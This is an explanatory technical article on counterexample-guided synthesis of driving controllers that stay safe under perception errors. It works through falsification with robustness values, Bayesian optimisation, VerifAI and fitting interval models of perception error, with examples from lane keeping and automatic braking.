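# Counterexample-guided synthesis of controllers that stay safe under perception errors in lane keeping and automatic braking

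## Driving on the output of a learned perception module

A car that keeps its lane or brakes by itself depends on quantities that no onboard instrument measures directly, such as its distance from the middle of the lane. A perception module estimates these quantities from sensor data such as camera images, and a controller uses the estimates to steer or brake. The module often contains a neural network, and its estimates are sometimes wrong. Counterexample-guided synthesis chooses a controller that keeps the car safe despite those errors. It searches a simulator for unsafe runs and fits the controller to the perception errors in those runs, without changing the perception module. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and tests it on lane keeping and automatic braking.

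Control engineers routinely split the job into perception and control. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) traces this practice to the certainty equivalence principle, which is roughly that, under suitable assumptions, a designer can solve estimation and control separately and still get the best controller. But learned perception comes without a stated bound on its errors, and nobody has fully mapped how those errors depend on light, rain and fog.

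### One time step

Time runs in steps, i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step i the world is in a true state x_S(i), which includes the car's position, heading and speed and also its surroundings, for instance the time of day. The camera turns that state into an image (in a simulator, a renderer draws it). From the image the perception module computes an estimate y(i), and from the estimate the controller computes an action u(i), such as a steering command. The car moves, the world is in a new state, and the next image comes from there. Three equations describe the cycle:

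y(i) = h_S(x_S(i))

u(i) = π(p, y(i))

x_S(i+1) = f_S(x_S(i), u(i))

The function h_S combines the renderer and the perception module, so no image appears in the equations. The controller π has parameters p, the few numbers that the designer chooses. The dynamics f_S give the next state. The controller receives only y(i), not x_S(i). The vehicle, perception module and controller together form a closed loop.

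Ghosh and colleagues define a simulator as f_S, h_S and a set of possible initial states. They assume it is deterministic, so p and the initial state determine the whole run. A trace is the record of a run's states, estimates and actions. A safety specification φ_S gives the set of acceptable states for each step up to a final step H. A trace meets φ_S if its state is in the acceptable set at every step; otherwise it is a counterexample. Because the sets can change from step to step, a specification can also require the car to get somewhere by a deadline. The design problem is to find p such that the traces from all possible initial states meet φ_S.

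### Two running examples

In the lane-keeping example, a car drives along a straight, empty road. Steering depends on the lateral deviation d, the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and the relative orientation θ_Δ, the angle between the car's heading and the road. A compass, a map and GPS supply θ_Δ, which is assumed to be exact. The deviation has to be estimated from camera images. Image processing finds the lane boundaries, and a regression uses them to compute the estimate d̂. The steering command is p1·θ_Δ + p2·d̂, where the designer chooses p1 and p2. The car starts up to 0.4 m off centre. It must never deviate by more than 1 m, and within four seconds it must come within 0.3 m of the centre and point within 0.1 radians of the road's direction.

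In the braking example, a broken-down car blocks two lanes, and construction cones warn traffic. A neural network detects the cones in the camera image and draws a box around them, and the size of the box gives D̂, an estimate of the distance D to the cones. (The 2021 paper also writes d for this distance.) While D̂ is greater than p1, the controller slows the car to p2 metres per second, whatever the exact value of D̂. Once D̂ is p1 or less, the controller brakes at v²/(2D̂), the constant deceleration that stops a car travelling at speed v in a distance D̂. Braking as hard and as early as possible would keep the car off the cones, but a car following behind could then get too close, so the specification requires a gap both in front and behind.

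### Why average accuracy does not settle safety

Lane keeping already works well under normal conditions. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems in production cars, reports that they deviate from the lane centre by around 0.15 m in those conditions, and mostly by less than 0.1 m. However, a safety specification covers every trace, including rare ones. Ghosh and colleagues found unsafe lane-keeping runs by directed search, but these did not occur among the runs they generated uniformly at random.

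Whether a perception error does harm depends on where it happens, which an average error over test images does not show. In the braking example, with p1 = 25 m and p2 = 7 m/s (close to the first values synthesized there), consider a car that has already slowed to 7 m/s and whose distance estimate D̂ is 15 m too short. If the cones are 60 m away, D̂ is 45 m, which is still above p1, so the car continues at 7 m/s, as it would with a perfect estimate. If the cones are 26 m away, D̂ is 11 m, and the car immediately brakes at 7²/(2 × 11), or about 2.2 m/s². With a perfect estimate, it would have rolled for another metre and then braked at about 1 m/s². If the estimates stay 15 m short, the car stops 15 m before the cones, and a driver close behind who is braking for the cones' actual position can run into it.

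In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) identified the starting conditions from which an image classifier's errors can make an automatic braking system unsafe. They analysed the system under two extreme assumptions, that the classifier is always right and that it is always wrong. Starting conditions that are safe under the first assumption but unsafe under the second make up what they call the region of uncertainty. Everywhere else, the car either crashes even with perfect perception or stays safe even when perception always fails, so there is little point in looking for classifier errors there.

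In recorded traffic, most perception errors seem to be harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) computed how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each missed or phantom object that three perception systems produced on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. Ranking systems by their number of errors can also be misleading. On one of the datasets, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms would have required about 50% more needless braking. These figures come from recordings in which no controller reacts, and Kaul and colleagues offer them for screening failures, not for certifying safety.

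*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) scores lane detection and object detection jointly because an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. Missing a vehicle in the next lane does little harm while the lane estimate keeps the car in its own lane, but it may lead to a collision if the lane estimate is also wrong.

Recordings are also limited because the next image is already fixed, whereas on the road it depends on the last action. A slightly wrong d̂ moves the car a little off centre, and the perception module may do worse on the image from there. In the lane-keeping simulations, the error in d̂ was small when the car was near the centre and pointing straight but unpredictably large elsewhere, so one modest error could bring the car to a place where the next error was larger.

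*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) compares the two ways of testing directly. Sato and Chen tested four lane detectors in 100 closed-loop runs of one second each and recorded the largest deviation from the lane centre. They computed the steering from each frame, then synthesised the next frame for the car's resulting position. On unaltered roads, the detectors' average accuracy, the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the annotated line, ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, but their average deviations hardly differed, at 0.18 to 0.21 m. Sato and Chen then added a patch to the road surface, designed to mislead the detectors. The car now strayed least with PolyLaneNet, by 0.38 m, although that detector came third in accuracy and last on the F1 score, the other standard measure.

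Sato and Chen also report correlations of −0.55 or lower between the standard scores and the deviation on unaltered roads, and conclude that better scores may have made driving worse. That conclusion looks doubtful, because lower deviation is better, so a useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with it. The rankings are better evidence, though they come from only four detectors and one-second runs.

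Accurate perception does not guarantee a safe action either. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studies driving models that produce actions without a separate controller. It describes a gap between perception and action in which evidence of a hazard is available to the model, but changing that evidence changes the planned motion too little.

### Why the direct routes are hard

Designing the controller as if the perception module's estimates were exact would first require a proof that the module is correct. That proof would need a specification, a mathematical statement of the right output for each image. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, as Dreossi and colleagues point out, and nobody knows how to write down which of them show a lane and where its centre lies. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, considered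 such specifications hard, perhaps impossible, to write and proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, make the same case for lane keeping. Thresholds on pixel brightness will not define a lane, but it is easy to state that the car must stay inside one. The specification φ_S follows this advice by constraining the car's position and heading rather than pixels.

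Ghosh and colleagues say that solving for p directly in the simulator, given φ_S, is usually intractable. The functions f_S and h_S are large programs (a physics engine, a renderer, a neural network) with no compact formula that a solver could use. Each run yields one trace from one initial state, but the design problem covers all initial states, so even a thousand safe runs would not prove that the untested states are safe.

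An older remedy from robust control is to ignore the perception module and keep only a bound on its error. The estimate may be off by up to b, in either direction and at any time, and the controller has to cope with the worst case. In the lane-keeping example, no controller can pass if b is 0.4 m. Suppose two cars have the same speed and heading, but one starts 0.4 m to the left of the centre and the other 0.4 m to the right. An estimate halfway between their positions is within 0.4 m of the truth for both, so the bound allows both cars to receive it at every step. Identical estimates produce identical steering, so the cars stay 0.8 m apart. The strip they have to reach is only 0.6 m wide, so at least one of them misses it, whatever p is.

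The bound is so restrictive because it applies everywhere. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) warn of "drastic conservatism" in safety guarantees that rest on error bounds, and observe that real errors vary with the state. For example, motion blur gets worse with speed. They therefore give different regions of the state space different bounds. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also use state-dependent bounds, with which they steered a small wheeled robot around obstacles using images from its own camera.

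### The method in outline

Ghosh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, posted their method in 2019 and published it at the American Control Conference in 2021. It starts with a surrogate, a simple model of vehicle and perception that maps each true state to a set of possible estimates. At first, each set contains only the exact value. A synthesis program looks for controller parameters p that make every trace of the surrogate safe. A program called a falsifier then tests the resulting controller in the full simulator, searching initial conditions and environment settings for counterexamples. The search is guided by a measure of how close each trace came to a violation. If the falsifier finds counterexamples, a fitting program rebuilds the surrogate so that its sets cover the estimates in those traces, and synthesis begins again. The loop succeeds when the falsifier finds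 nothing within a fixed number of attempts, and fails when no parameters make the surrogate safe or when new counterexamples leave the surrogate unchanged.

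## Finding counterexamples with a falsifier

Temporal logic provides a specification that a program can check on any trace, and a number for how close each trace came to a violation. A falsifier needs the specification to search for counterexamples, and it works much better with the number.

Signal temporal logic, a common choice, starts from inequalities about quantities recorded over time, such as |d| ≤ 1. The user joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. Leaving the heading aside, the lane-keeping specification becomes:

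always, over the whole run: |d| ≤ 1 m

and eventually, within 4 s: |d| ≤ 0.3 m

Ghosh and colleagues write it in metric temporal logic, a close relative with the same two operators.

### The robustness value by hand

A formula of this kind is either true or false of a trace. The robustness value replaces that answer with a number, positive if the trace meets the specification and negative if it violates it. A few rules are enough to compute it:

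- For an inequality such as |d| ≤ 1 at one moment, take the margin, 1 − |d|.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values; for "or", take the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest value in the window; for "eventually", take the largest.

In this example, a car starts 0.40 m off centre, drifts further out and then comes back. We use five steps to keep the arithmetic simple, although a simulator would record many more.

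| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation d (m) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Margin to 1 m | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Margin to 0.3 m | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin to 1 m, which is 0.35 m. "Eventually" takes the largest margin to 0.3 m, which is +0.10 m; the earlier negative margins don't matter because the offset only has to fall below 0.3 m once. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the trace meets the specification with a robustness value of 0.10, or 10 cm. If the car had still been 0.32 m out at four seconds, the largest margin to 0.3 m would have been −0.02 m. The trace would then violate the specification by 2 cm, making it a counterexample, even though the car never came near the 1 m limit.

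The full specification also requires the car to point within 0.1 radians of the road's direction. The rules take the smaller of the heading and deviation margins, treating 0.05 radians as equal to 0.05 m. The heading margin can never exceed 0.1, however well the car drives, so the result can reflect only the heading and miss changes in the deviation. Ghosh and colleagues run a separate search for each safety property, which removes some of this interference.

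### Bug-finding as minimisation

Let w stand for everything the falsifier may set, such as the car's starting position and the colour of another vehicle. If the controller parameters p are fixed and the simulator is deterministic, w determines the trace and therefore its robustness value ρ(w). The falsifier then looks for a counterexample by minimizing ρ(w), and can stop at the first negative value.

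*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example of what a robustness value adds to a pass-or-fail test. A car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, and the search sets seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 at the 20-second mark. A pass-or-fail test would give this run the same result as one in which the car never moves. The robustness value is +0.42, which shows that the run came close to breaking the limit. A small change from there, to full throttle throughout, gives −0.21, which is a violation.

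Still, ρ(w) is hard to minimise. It has no known formula, each evaluation requires a simulation, and the minima and maxima in its definition create kinks. It can also be flat. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 for specifications about gear changes, which depend on a signal with only a few possible values. Where the value is constant, the search cannot tell which changes to w would lower it.

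### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Ghosh and colleagues search with Bayesian optimisation, which spends computation between simulations in order to need fewer of them. They build on Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, where the procedure runs as follows:

1. Simulate a few settings w, often random ones, and record their robustness values.
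2. Fit a Gaussian process to these values. This is a probabilistic model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For every setting, tried or not, it gives a predicted value m(w) and a standard deviation σ(w), which is small near settings already simulated and large far from them.
3. Simulate next the setting with the smallest value of m(w) − √β·σ(w). This is a pessimistic guess at the robustness value, and β controls how pessimistic.
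4. Add the result to the data, refit the model and return to step 3, until the search has found a counterexample or used up its budget.

Suppose √β is 2 and the search is choosing between two settings. One is close to an earlier near miss and has a predicted value of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its pessimistic guess is 0.06. The other is in an unexplored corner and has a predicted value of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its pessimistic guess is 0.00. The search tries the corner first because its guess is lower. If the simulation there returns 0.35, the uncertainty around that point shrinks, its pessimistic guess rises, and the search next tries a setting close to the near miss. The search therefore divides its runs between settings with low predicted values and settings with high uncertainty.

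The usual settings for a Gaussian process assume a smooth function, but ρ(w) has kinks. A method from 2018 instead fits a separate model to the margin of each inequality, which is usually smooth, and then combines the models' pessimistic estimates using the same minimum and maximum operations. In a small test, the task was to minimize the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65 for w between 0 and 10. Separate models found the minimum after about five steps in all 15 attempts. A single model of the combined function took more than 35 steps, and in five attempts it never found the minimum.

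Searching with a poor model can be less effective than random sampling. In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues also tested a learned controller that has to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and gave each method 200 runs. The search found far more counterexamples than random sampling when it used separate models, but fewer when it used a single model, which fit so poorly that it directed the search to the wrong settings.

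Another of these tests resembles automatic braking. A car approaches an obstacle 5 m away, and at each of 100 time steps the search chooses a sensor reading that places the obstacle anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 m. With 250 runs, Bayesian optimisation found more counterexamples than random sampling, and in its worst one the car overshot the obstacle by 1.4 cm on average, compared with 0.7 cm for random sampling. The search sets the sensor errors directly in this test, but when the closed loop includes a renderer and a real perception module, it can only change the scene, and the errors depend on how the module responds.

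### What VerifAI searches

The lane-keeping and braking studies use VerifAI as their falsifier. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues built this toolkit for this kind of closed loop (*VERIFAI*, 2019). It searches over meaningful features of a scene instead of pixels. The user gives each feature a range, VerifAI picks values from these ranges and sends them to the simulator, and a monitor computes the robustness value of the resulting trace. Weather can be one of the features if the simulator can render it.

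In one test, a car had to steer around a disabled car and some traffic cones. The search could change the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the disabled car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car under test. When the disabled car was orange, the neural network failed to detect the cones in front of it. The lane change, which should have begun 15 m from the cones, began too late, and the car crashed. No one had singled out colour as a likely cause of failure, but the search could find the problem only because colour was one of the things it could change.

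Users can also describe the scene in Scenic, a programming language that allows positions and other properties to be random. One Scenic program recreates a 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona, between a car going straight and a car turning left, with stopped traffic blocking the view. It places one stopped car up to half a metre to either side of a point in its lane and a second five to eight metres behind it, so each run produces a different version of the scene. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) extended Scenic so that searches guided by earlier results can use it. The study applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and used a flight simulator to generate the images.

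VerifAI offers several ways of choosing the next scene. Uniform random sampling and Halton sequences ignore earlier results, but Halton sequences spread points more evenly than random sampling does. Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method use earlier results. The cross-entropy method gradually shifts its random choices towards settings that scored badly.

Such guidance helps more when failures are rarer. If a fraction q of all settings is unsafe, n uniform samples all miss the unsafe settings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1/10, a few dozen runs are usually enough to find one. For q = 1/10,000, a thousand runs find none about 90% of the time. Uniform sampling missed the lane-keeping counterexamples, which were rare.

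The 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, provides a broader comparison. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce its results for 21 specifications. Each tool had ten attempts per specification, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Uniform sampling found a counterexample in all ten attempts for 12 specifications, sometimes within ten simulations on average, but never found one for six others. The best guided tool on each specification succeeded in all ten attempts, and it needed only a few simulations on some of the six where uniform sampling always failed.

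Uniform sampling has the advantage that its share of unsafe runs estimates how common unsafe settings are within the chosen ranges. A guided search deliberately concentrates on unsafe settings, so its share of failures doesn't estimate how often the car would fail.

### Compositional falsification

A search, guided or not, can waste runs on harmless perception errors. Dreossi and colleagues avoid much of this waste by looking for misread images only in the region of uncertainty. Their compositional method analyses the vehicle and the classifier separately and then combines the results.

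The main experiment uses a model of a car with automatic emergency braking, built in the engineering simulator Simulink. The car approaches a stationary car. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier that detects whether there is a car ahead. If the classifier detects one, the system enters a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver does not, the system brakes by itself, and it brakes fully once a collision is unavoidable. The initial speed ranges from 0 to 40 mph and the initial distance from 0 to 60 m. The specification requires the distance to always stay above zero.

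To find the region of uncertainty, they replace the real classifier first with an optimistic one, which is always right, and then with a pessimistic one, which is always wrong. Neither needs an image, so the simulator only has to cover combinations of speed and distance. The region is the part of U⁺ outside U⁻, where U⁺ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the optimistic classifier and U⁻ is the set that are safe with the pessimistic one. In this model, the whole region lies beyond 30 m because the system does not use the classifier at shorter distances.

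The next step is to search for images that the real classifier misreads. Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert highway and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations on two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, and interpolated between the results to map where each one fails. On 300 random pictures, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results in 8.7% of cases and from Inception-v3's in 17.3%. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss cars in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training images included too few cars in the middle.

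The last step puts the real classifier back into the model. For a starting condition in the region of uncertainty, the map suggests a picture at the matching distance that AlexNet probably misreads, and a falsifier runs the whole system with it. These are the results for AlexNet:

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Picture of the car ahead | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | middle of the road, misread | −24.60 |
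| 27 | 45 | middle of the road, misread | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | moved to the right, read correctly | +9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | middle of the road, misread | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | moved to the left, read correctly | +12.41 |
| 28 | 50 | misread | +9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | misread | +7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | misread | +7.67 |

Since the specification concerns only distance, the robustness value is the smallest distance during the run. A value of +9.09 means the car never came closer than about 9 m. A value of −24.60 must mean the simulated car drove through the obstacle and ended up 24.6 m beyond it, since the model does not stop the run at a collision.

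The paired rows are the most informative. At 27 mph and 45 m, moving the other car sideways turns a crash into a safe stop without changing the physics of stopping, so the perception error caused the crash. The last three rows show errors that did no harm. The region of uncertainty marks where the car would crash if the classifier were wrong all the time, so one misread picture there does not necessarily cause a crash.

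Inception-v3 made another harmless error when it missed a car in one picture surrounded by pictures it classified correctly. The car was 4.88 m away, where the braking system relies on radar. The set of unsafe speeds at that distance was the same with and without the error.

For a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows and connected it to the brakes of a car in Udacity's driving simulator. The network reached 95% accuracy on held-out images. They varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of misread images and an isolated one. Most of the misread images they then tried in the simulator led to a collision. In this experiment they skipped the optimistic and pessimistic classifiers and searched the full system directly.

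The division of labour suits classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, because "always wrong" has one clear meaning for them. An estimate such as d̂ can be wrong by any amount, so a pessimistic version needs a limit on the error, and a large limit would make nearly every starting condition uncertain. Someone must also specify which picture corresponds to which position of the car. In the Simulink experiment, the user did this by hand.

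### Counterexamples, adversarial images and failed component tests

As the harmless errors show, a wrong answer from the perception module is not always a counterexample. A component test compares the module's output with the right answer on one image. Inception-v3 failed such a test at 4.88 m, but the error had no consequences for the car. Adversarial images are more artificial, because someone alters an image slightly, often pixel by pixel, until the network errs. These changes show that the network is fragile, but they may not correspond to any possible arrangement of road, light and vehicles. In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues objected that such local changes are often not meaningful for a system in motion.

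A counterexample is a complete trace from conditions that the simulator can produce. Several small perception errors in a row may be enough to cause one, and some counterexamples contain no perception error at all. In the braking model, the starting conditions outside U⁺ lead to a crash even with a perfect classifier, because the car is too fast and too close. Handling such a trace requires a different controller or a narrower specification, and fitting a model of perception error to it would not help.

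A failure found in the simulator may not occur on the road. The orange car is a plausible failure because orange cars exist and the network confuses them with cones for an understandable reason. But a renderer may also draw surfaces or shadows in ways that confuse a network trained on real photographs, and a falsifier will find these failures just as readily.

### Falsifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent falsifiers use language models to choose the next simulation or to write the scenarios. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' program chooses simulations by giving a language model the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, earlier runs with their robustness values, and the moment in each run that determined the value. The model then generates the next input. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and at most 100 simulations per attempt, this method ranked first on 14 of the 21 ARCH-COMP specifications,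 including two ties. On six specifications, it found a counterexample with the first simulation in all ten attempts.

A purely numerical search has no information before its first simulation, but a language model can use the names of the inputs and outputs. When a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, received only numbered inputs and robustness values for the speed-limit problem, it failed in one attempt out of ten and otherwise needed 25.2 simulations on average. Given the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" and the specification, it needed 1.4. The method did badly where common sense about the signals didn't help. On four specifications, gpt-5-mini found no counterexample in any attempt, while the best ARCH-COMP tool always succeeded, though with a larger budget. None of these benchmarks includes a camera. A language model may guess that full throttle leads to speeding, but it is much less clear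 that it could guess which colour of car confuses a particular neural network.

Other groups use language models to write the scenarios and leave the search to conventional methods. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn collision reports from California's Department of Motor Vehicles into Scenic programs. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and usually needed minor corrections by hand. They added these 27 near-accident scenarios to 200 scenarios of ordinary traffic and used VerifAI to draw 30 variations of each. They tested two driving programs, one following fixed rules and the other trained by trial and error.

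Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 76.6% and 99.3% of the variations produced a counterexample. A counterexample here is a run that breaks any of a long list of rules, such as staying in the middle of the lane and avoiding collisions, so not every counterexample is a collision. The near-accident scenarios were harder for the rule-following program, whose share of counterexamples in scenes without pedestrians or cyclists rose from 76.6% to 99.3%. The trained program broke at least one rule in about 97% of such scenes, whether or not they were near-accidents.

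*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) also starts from crash reports and runs the resulting Scenic programs against Autoware, an open-source driving system. The runs reproduced the expected violations and exposed others that human reviewers had not anticipated, some caused by failures in the control software.

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write temporal logic directly. Each part of a specification names the vehicle it may move, so that the attacking vehicle and the vehicle under test cannot cancel each other's manoeuvres. A type checker rejects drafts that break rules like this one and returns them for repair. The program then changes the simulated traffic as little as possible to satisfy the specification. Zeng and colleagues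 count a scenario as valid if the attack happens and the vehicle under test could still have avoided a collision.

On 400 cases of vehicles cutting in or braking ahead, the method produced a valid scenario 71% of the time, against 57% for a hand-written objective tuned separately for each type of scenario. The evidence on drafting by language models is weaker. Across six models, 152 of 698 attempts produced valid scenarios when the models wrote specifications, against 100 of 698 when they wrote optimisation code. However, the comparison that Zeng and colleagues had fixed in advance showed a difference of only four percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Checking the drafts did help, since the 111 first drafts that the type checker rejected gave 3 valid scenarios when run unchanged and 15 after repair. All these figures measure how often the method produced usable tests, not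 how often a driving system failed them.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts failures and does not use a language model. It tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, by repeatedly changing the behaviour of surrounding vehicles and keeping the variations that came closest to causing a failure. Out of 20,635 tests, 520 (about 2.5%) ended in a collision, a car that stopped moving or an unfinished trip. Manual analysis traced all 520 to 15 root causes, so the number of counterexamples is much larger than the number of distinct flaws. Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, and the failures they had produced disappeared.

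Zeng and colleagues also test planning, with scenarios that consist of vehicle movements without images. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing perception. It uses a simple highway simulator with no camera, and a language model corrupts the information the driving program receives about the car and nearby traffic. These tests take little compute and can show which errors would be dangerous. To find out whether a real perception module ever makes those errors, the falsifier has to run the module on rendered images.

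## Fitting a simple model of perception error

A counterexample pairs each estimate with the corresponding true state, because the simulator has access to both. The fitting program uses these pairs to build the surrogate, which replaces the simulator while the synthesis program searches for a safe controller.

### What the surrogate contains

The surrogate's state x_M = α(x_S) has only a few variables, which the map α computes from the full simulator state x_S. In the lane-keeping example, x_M consists of the deviation d, the relative orientation θ_Δ and the speed v, and α discards the car's absolute position and the time of day. In the braking example, x_M consists of only the distance D and the speed v.

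The dynamics f_M describe how the car moves. For a surrogate state and an action, f_M gives a set of possible next states, and this set must contain the state that the simulator would produce:

if x_S′ = f_S(x_S, u), then α(x_S′) ∈ f_M(α(x_S), u)

Often f_M has to allow more than one next state, because two simulator states can agree in d, θ_Δ and v but differ in something that α leaves out, such as the current angle of the front wheels. The car then moves differently from each.

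The perception relation h_M maps each surrogate state x_M to the set of estimates that the perception module might report. To produce a trace, one picks an estimate from h_M(x_M), computes the controller's action from it, picks a next state from f_M, and repeats. One initial state can therefore lead to many traces, and the controller parameters p must make all of them safe.

In Ghosh and colleagues' method, an expert supplies α, f_M, the surrogate's initial states and the specification φ_M. The dynamics can come from the laws of physics, with a simple allowance for uncertainty. h_M is the only part that has to come from data, because no such laws describe a neural network.

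If x_M has too few variables, h_M may have to contain so many different estimates that no controller can handle all of them. But each extra variable makes the synthesis problem harder to solve and leaves less data near each value of x_M.

### Truth plus error

Ghosh and colleagues write each part of h_M as an initial guess plus a set of errors:

h_M,i(x) = h*_i(x) ⊕ E_i(x)

Here i numbers the quantities that the perception module reports, not the time steps. The initial guess h*_i is the value that an exact module would report, which for the deviation is d. E_i(x) is the set of errors possible in state x. The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of the other. Since the initial guess is a single number, the sum only shifts the error set by that number, as in 0.7 ⊕ [0.1, 0.2] = [0.8, 0.9].

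*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) splits perception in the same way and explains the advantage. An engineer can design the controller for the true quantity and make it robust to the error. A safety analysis then needs only a bound on the error, not a model of the camera.

The formula treats each reported quantity separately, so it ignores any link between their errors. Suppose a module reports the distances to the left and right lane boundaries, and its typical mistake is to place the car too far to one side. One distance is then too long and the other too short, but separate error sets would also allow both to be too long at once. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck et al., 2025) avoids this by using zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides that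 can lie at an angle to the axes. Lane keeping does not have this problem because only d̂ has an error.

The fit has to meet one requirement. For every step i of every counterexample collected so far, the recorded estimate must lie in the surrogate's set:

y(i) ∈ h_M(α(x_S(i)))

A surrogate that allowed every possible estimate everywhere would satisfy this requirement, but no controller could be safe against it, so the sets also have to be small.

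### From traces to boxes and lines

The fitting program treats each reported quantity in turn:

1. Take every pair of true state and estimate from the counterexamples, and use α to reduce the state to x_M.
2. Sort the resulting points into clusters with a standard algorithm. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats. A Gaussian mixture instead fits several bell-shaped distributions, so its clusters can be elongated.
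3. Draw the smallest box around the states in each cluster. With one state variable the box is an interval, and with two it is a rectangle.
4. Find a line below the cluster's points and a line above them (with two state variables, these are planes). Inside the box, the error can take any value between the lines.
5. Where boxes overlap, allow the errors of every cluster involved. Outside all boxes, set the error to zero.

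Boxes can overlap because the clustering uses the estimate as well as the state. If the module sometimes reads 0.3 m too high and sometimes 0.3 m too low at the same deviation, the readings can form two clusters with the same box. The surrogate then allows errors near +0.3 m and −0.3 m but none in between.

Step 4 uses linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Ghosh and colleagues leave two details of this step unclear. One is that they describe the lines as bounds on the error, but their inequalities compare the lines with the estimates. Used as written, the inequalities would count the true value twice. For example, if the estimates at d = 0.7 lay between 0.87 and 1.05, adding the initial guess of 0.7 would move them to between 1.57 and 1.75. Subtracting the initial guess from the estimates before the fit removes the problem, and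 their plot of the lane-keeping data does show errors rather than estimates.

Ghosh and colleagues also give the linear program no objective, so even a lower line one kilometre below the points would be a valid solution, because it satisfies every inequality. The worked example below departs from their method by fitting errors and minimising the total slack, which is the sum of the vertical gaps between a line and the points.

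The objective minimises the total slack of both lines, which equals the total width of the band at the data points. Interval predictor models, which Lützow and colleagues review, also enclose all the data in the narrowest possible band. The technique goes back to interval regression in 1990. It offers a guarantee about how many new points will fall inside the band, but only if the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. Counterexamples don't meet this condition, because a guided search chooses each run based on earlier ones and neighbouring steps within a run are similar.

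### A cluster worked by hand

Suppose that one cluster contains four points, and that d is the only state variable. All values are in metres:

| True deviation d | Error d̂ − d | Upper line | Slack | Lower line | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

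The box is the interval from 0.5 to 1.0 m. For an upper line a·d + b, the total slack is 4(0.725a + b) − 1.10, where 0.725 is the average deviation and 1.10 is the sum of the errors. The line that minimises this slack is the one that is lowest at d = 0.725 without passing below any point. It passes through (0.6, 0.30) and (1.0, 0.50), so its equation is 0.5d and its total slack is 0.35 m. A horizontal line at 0.50 also stays on or above every point, but its total slack is 0.90 m.

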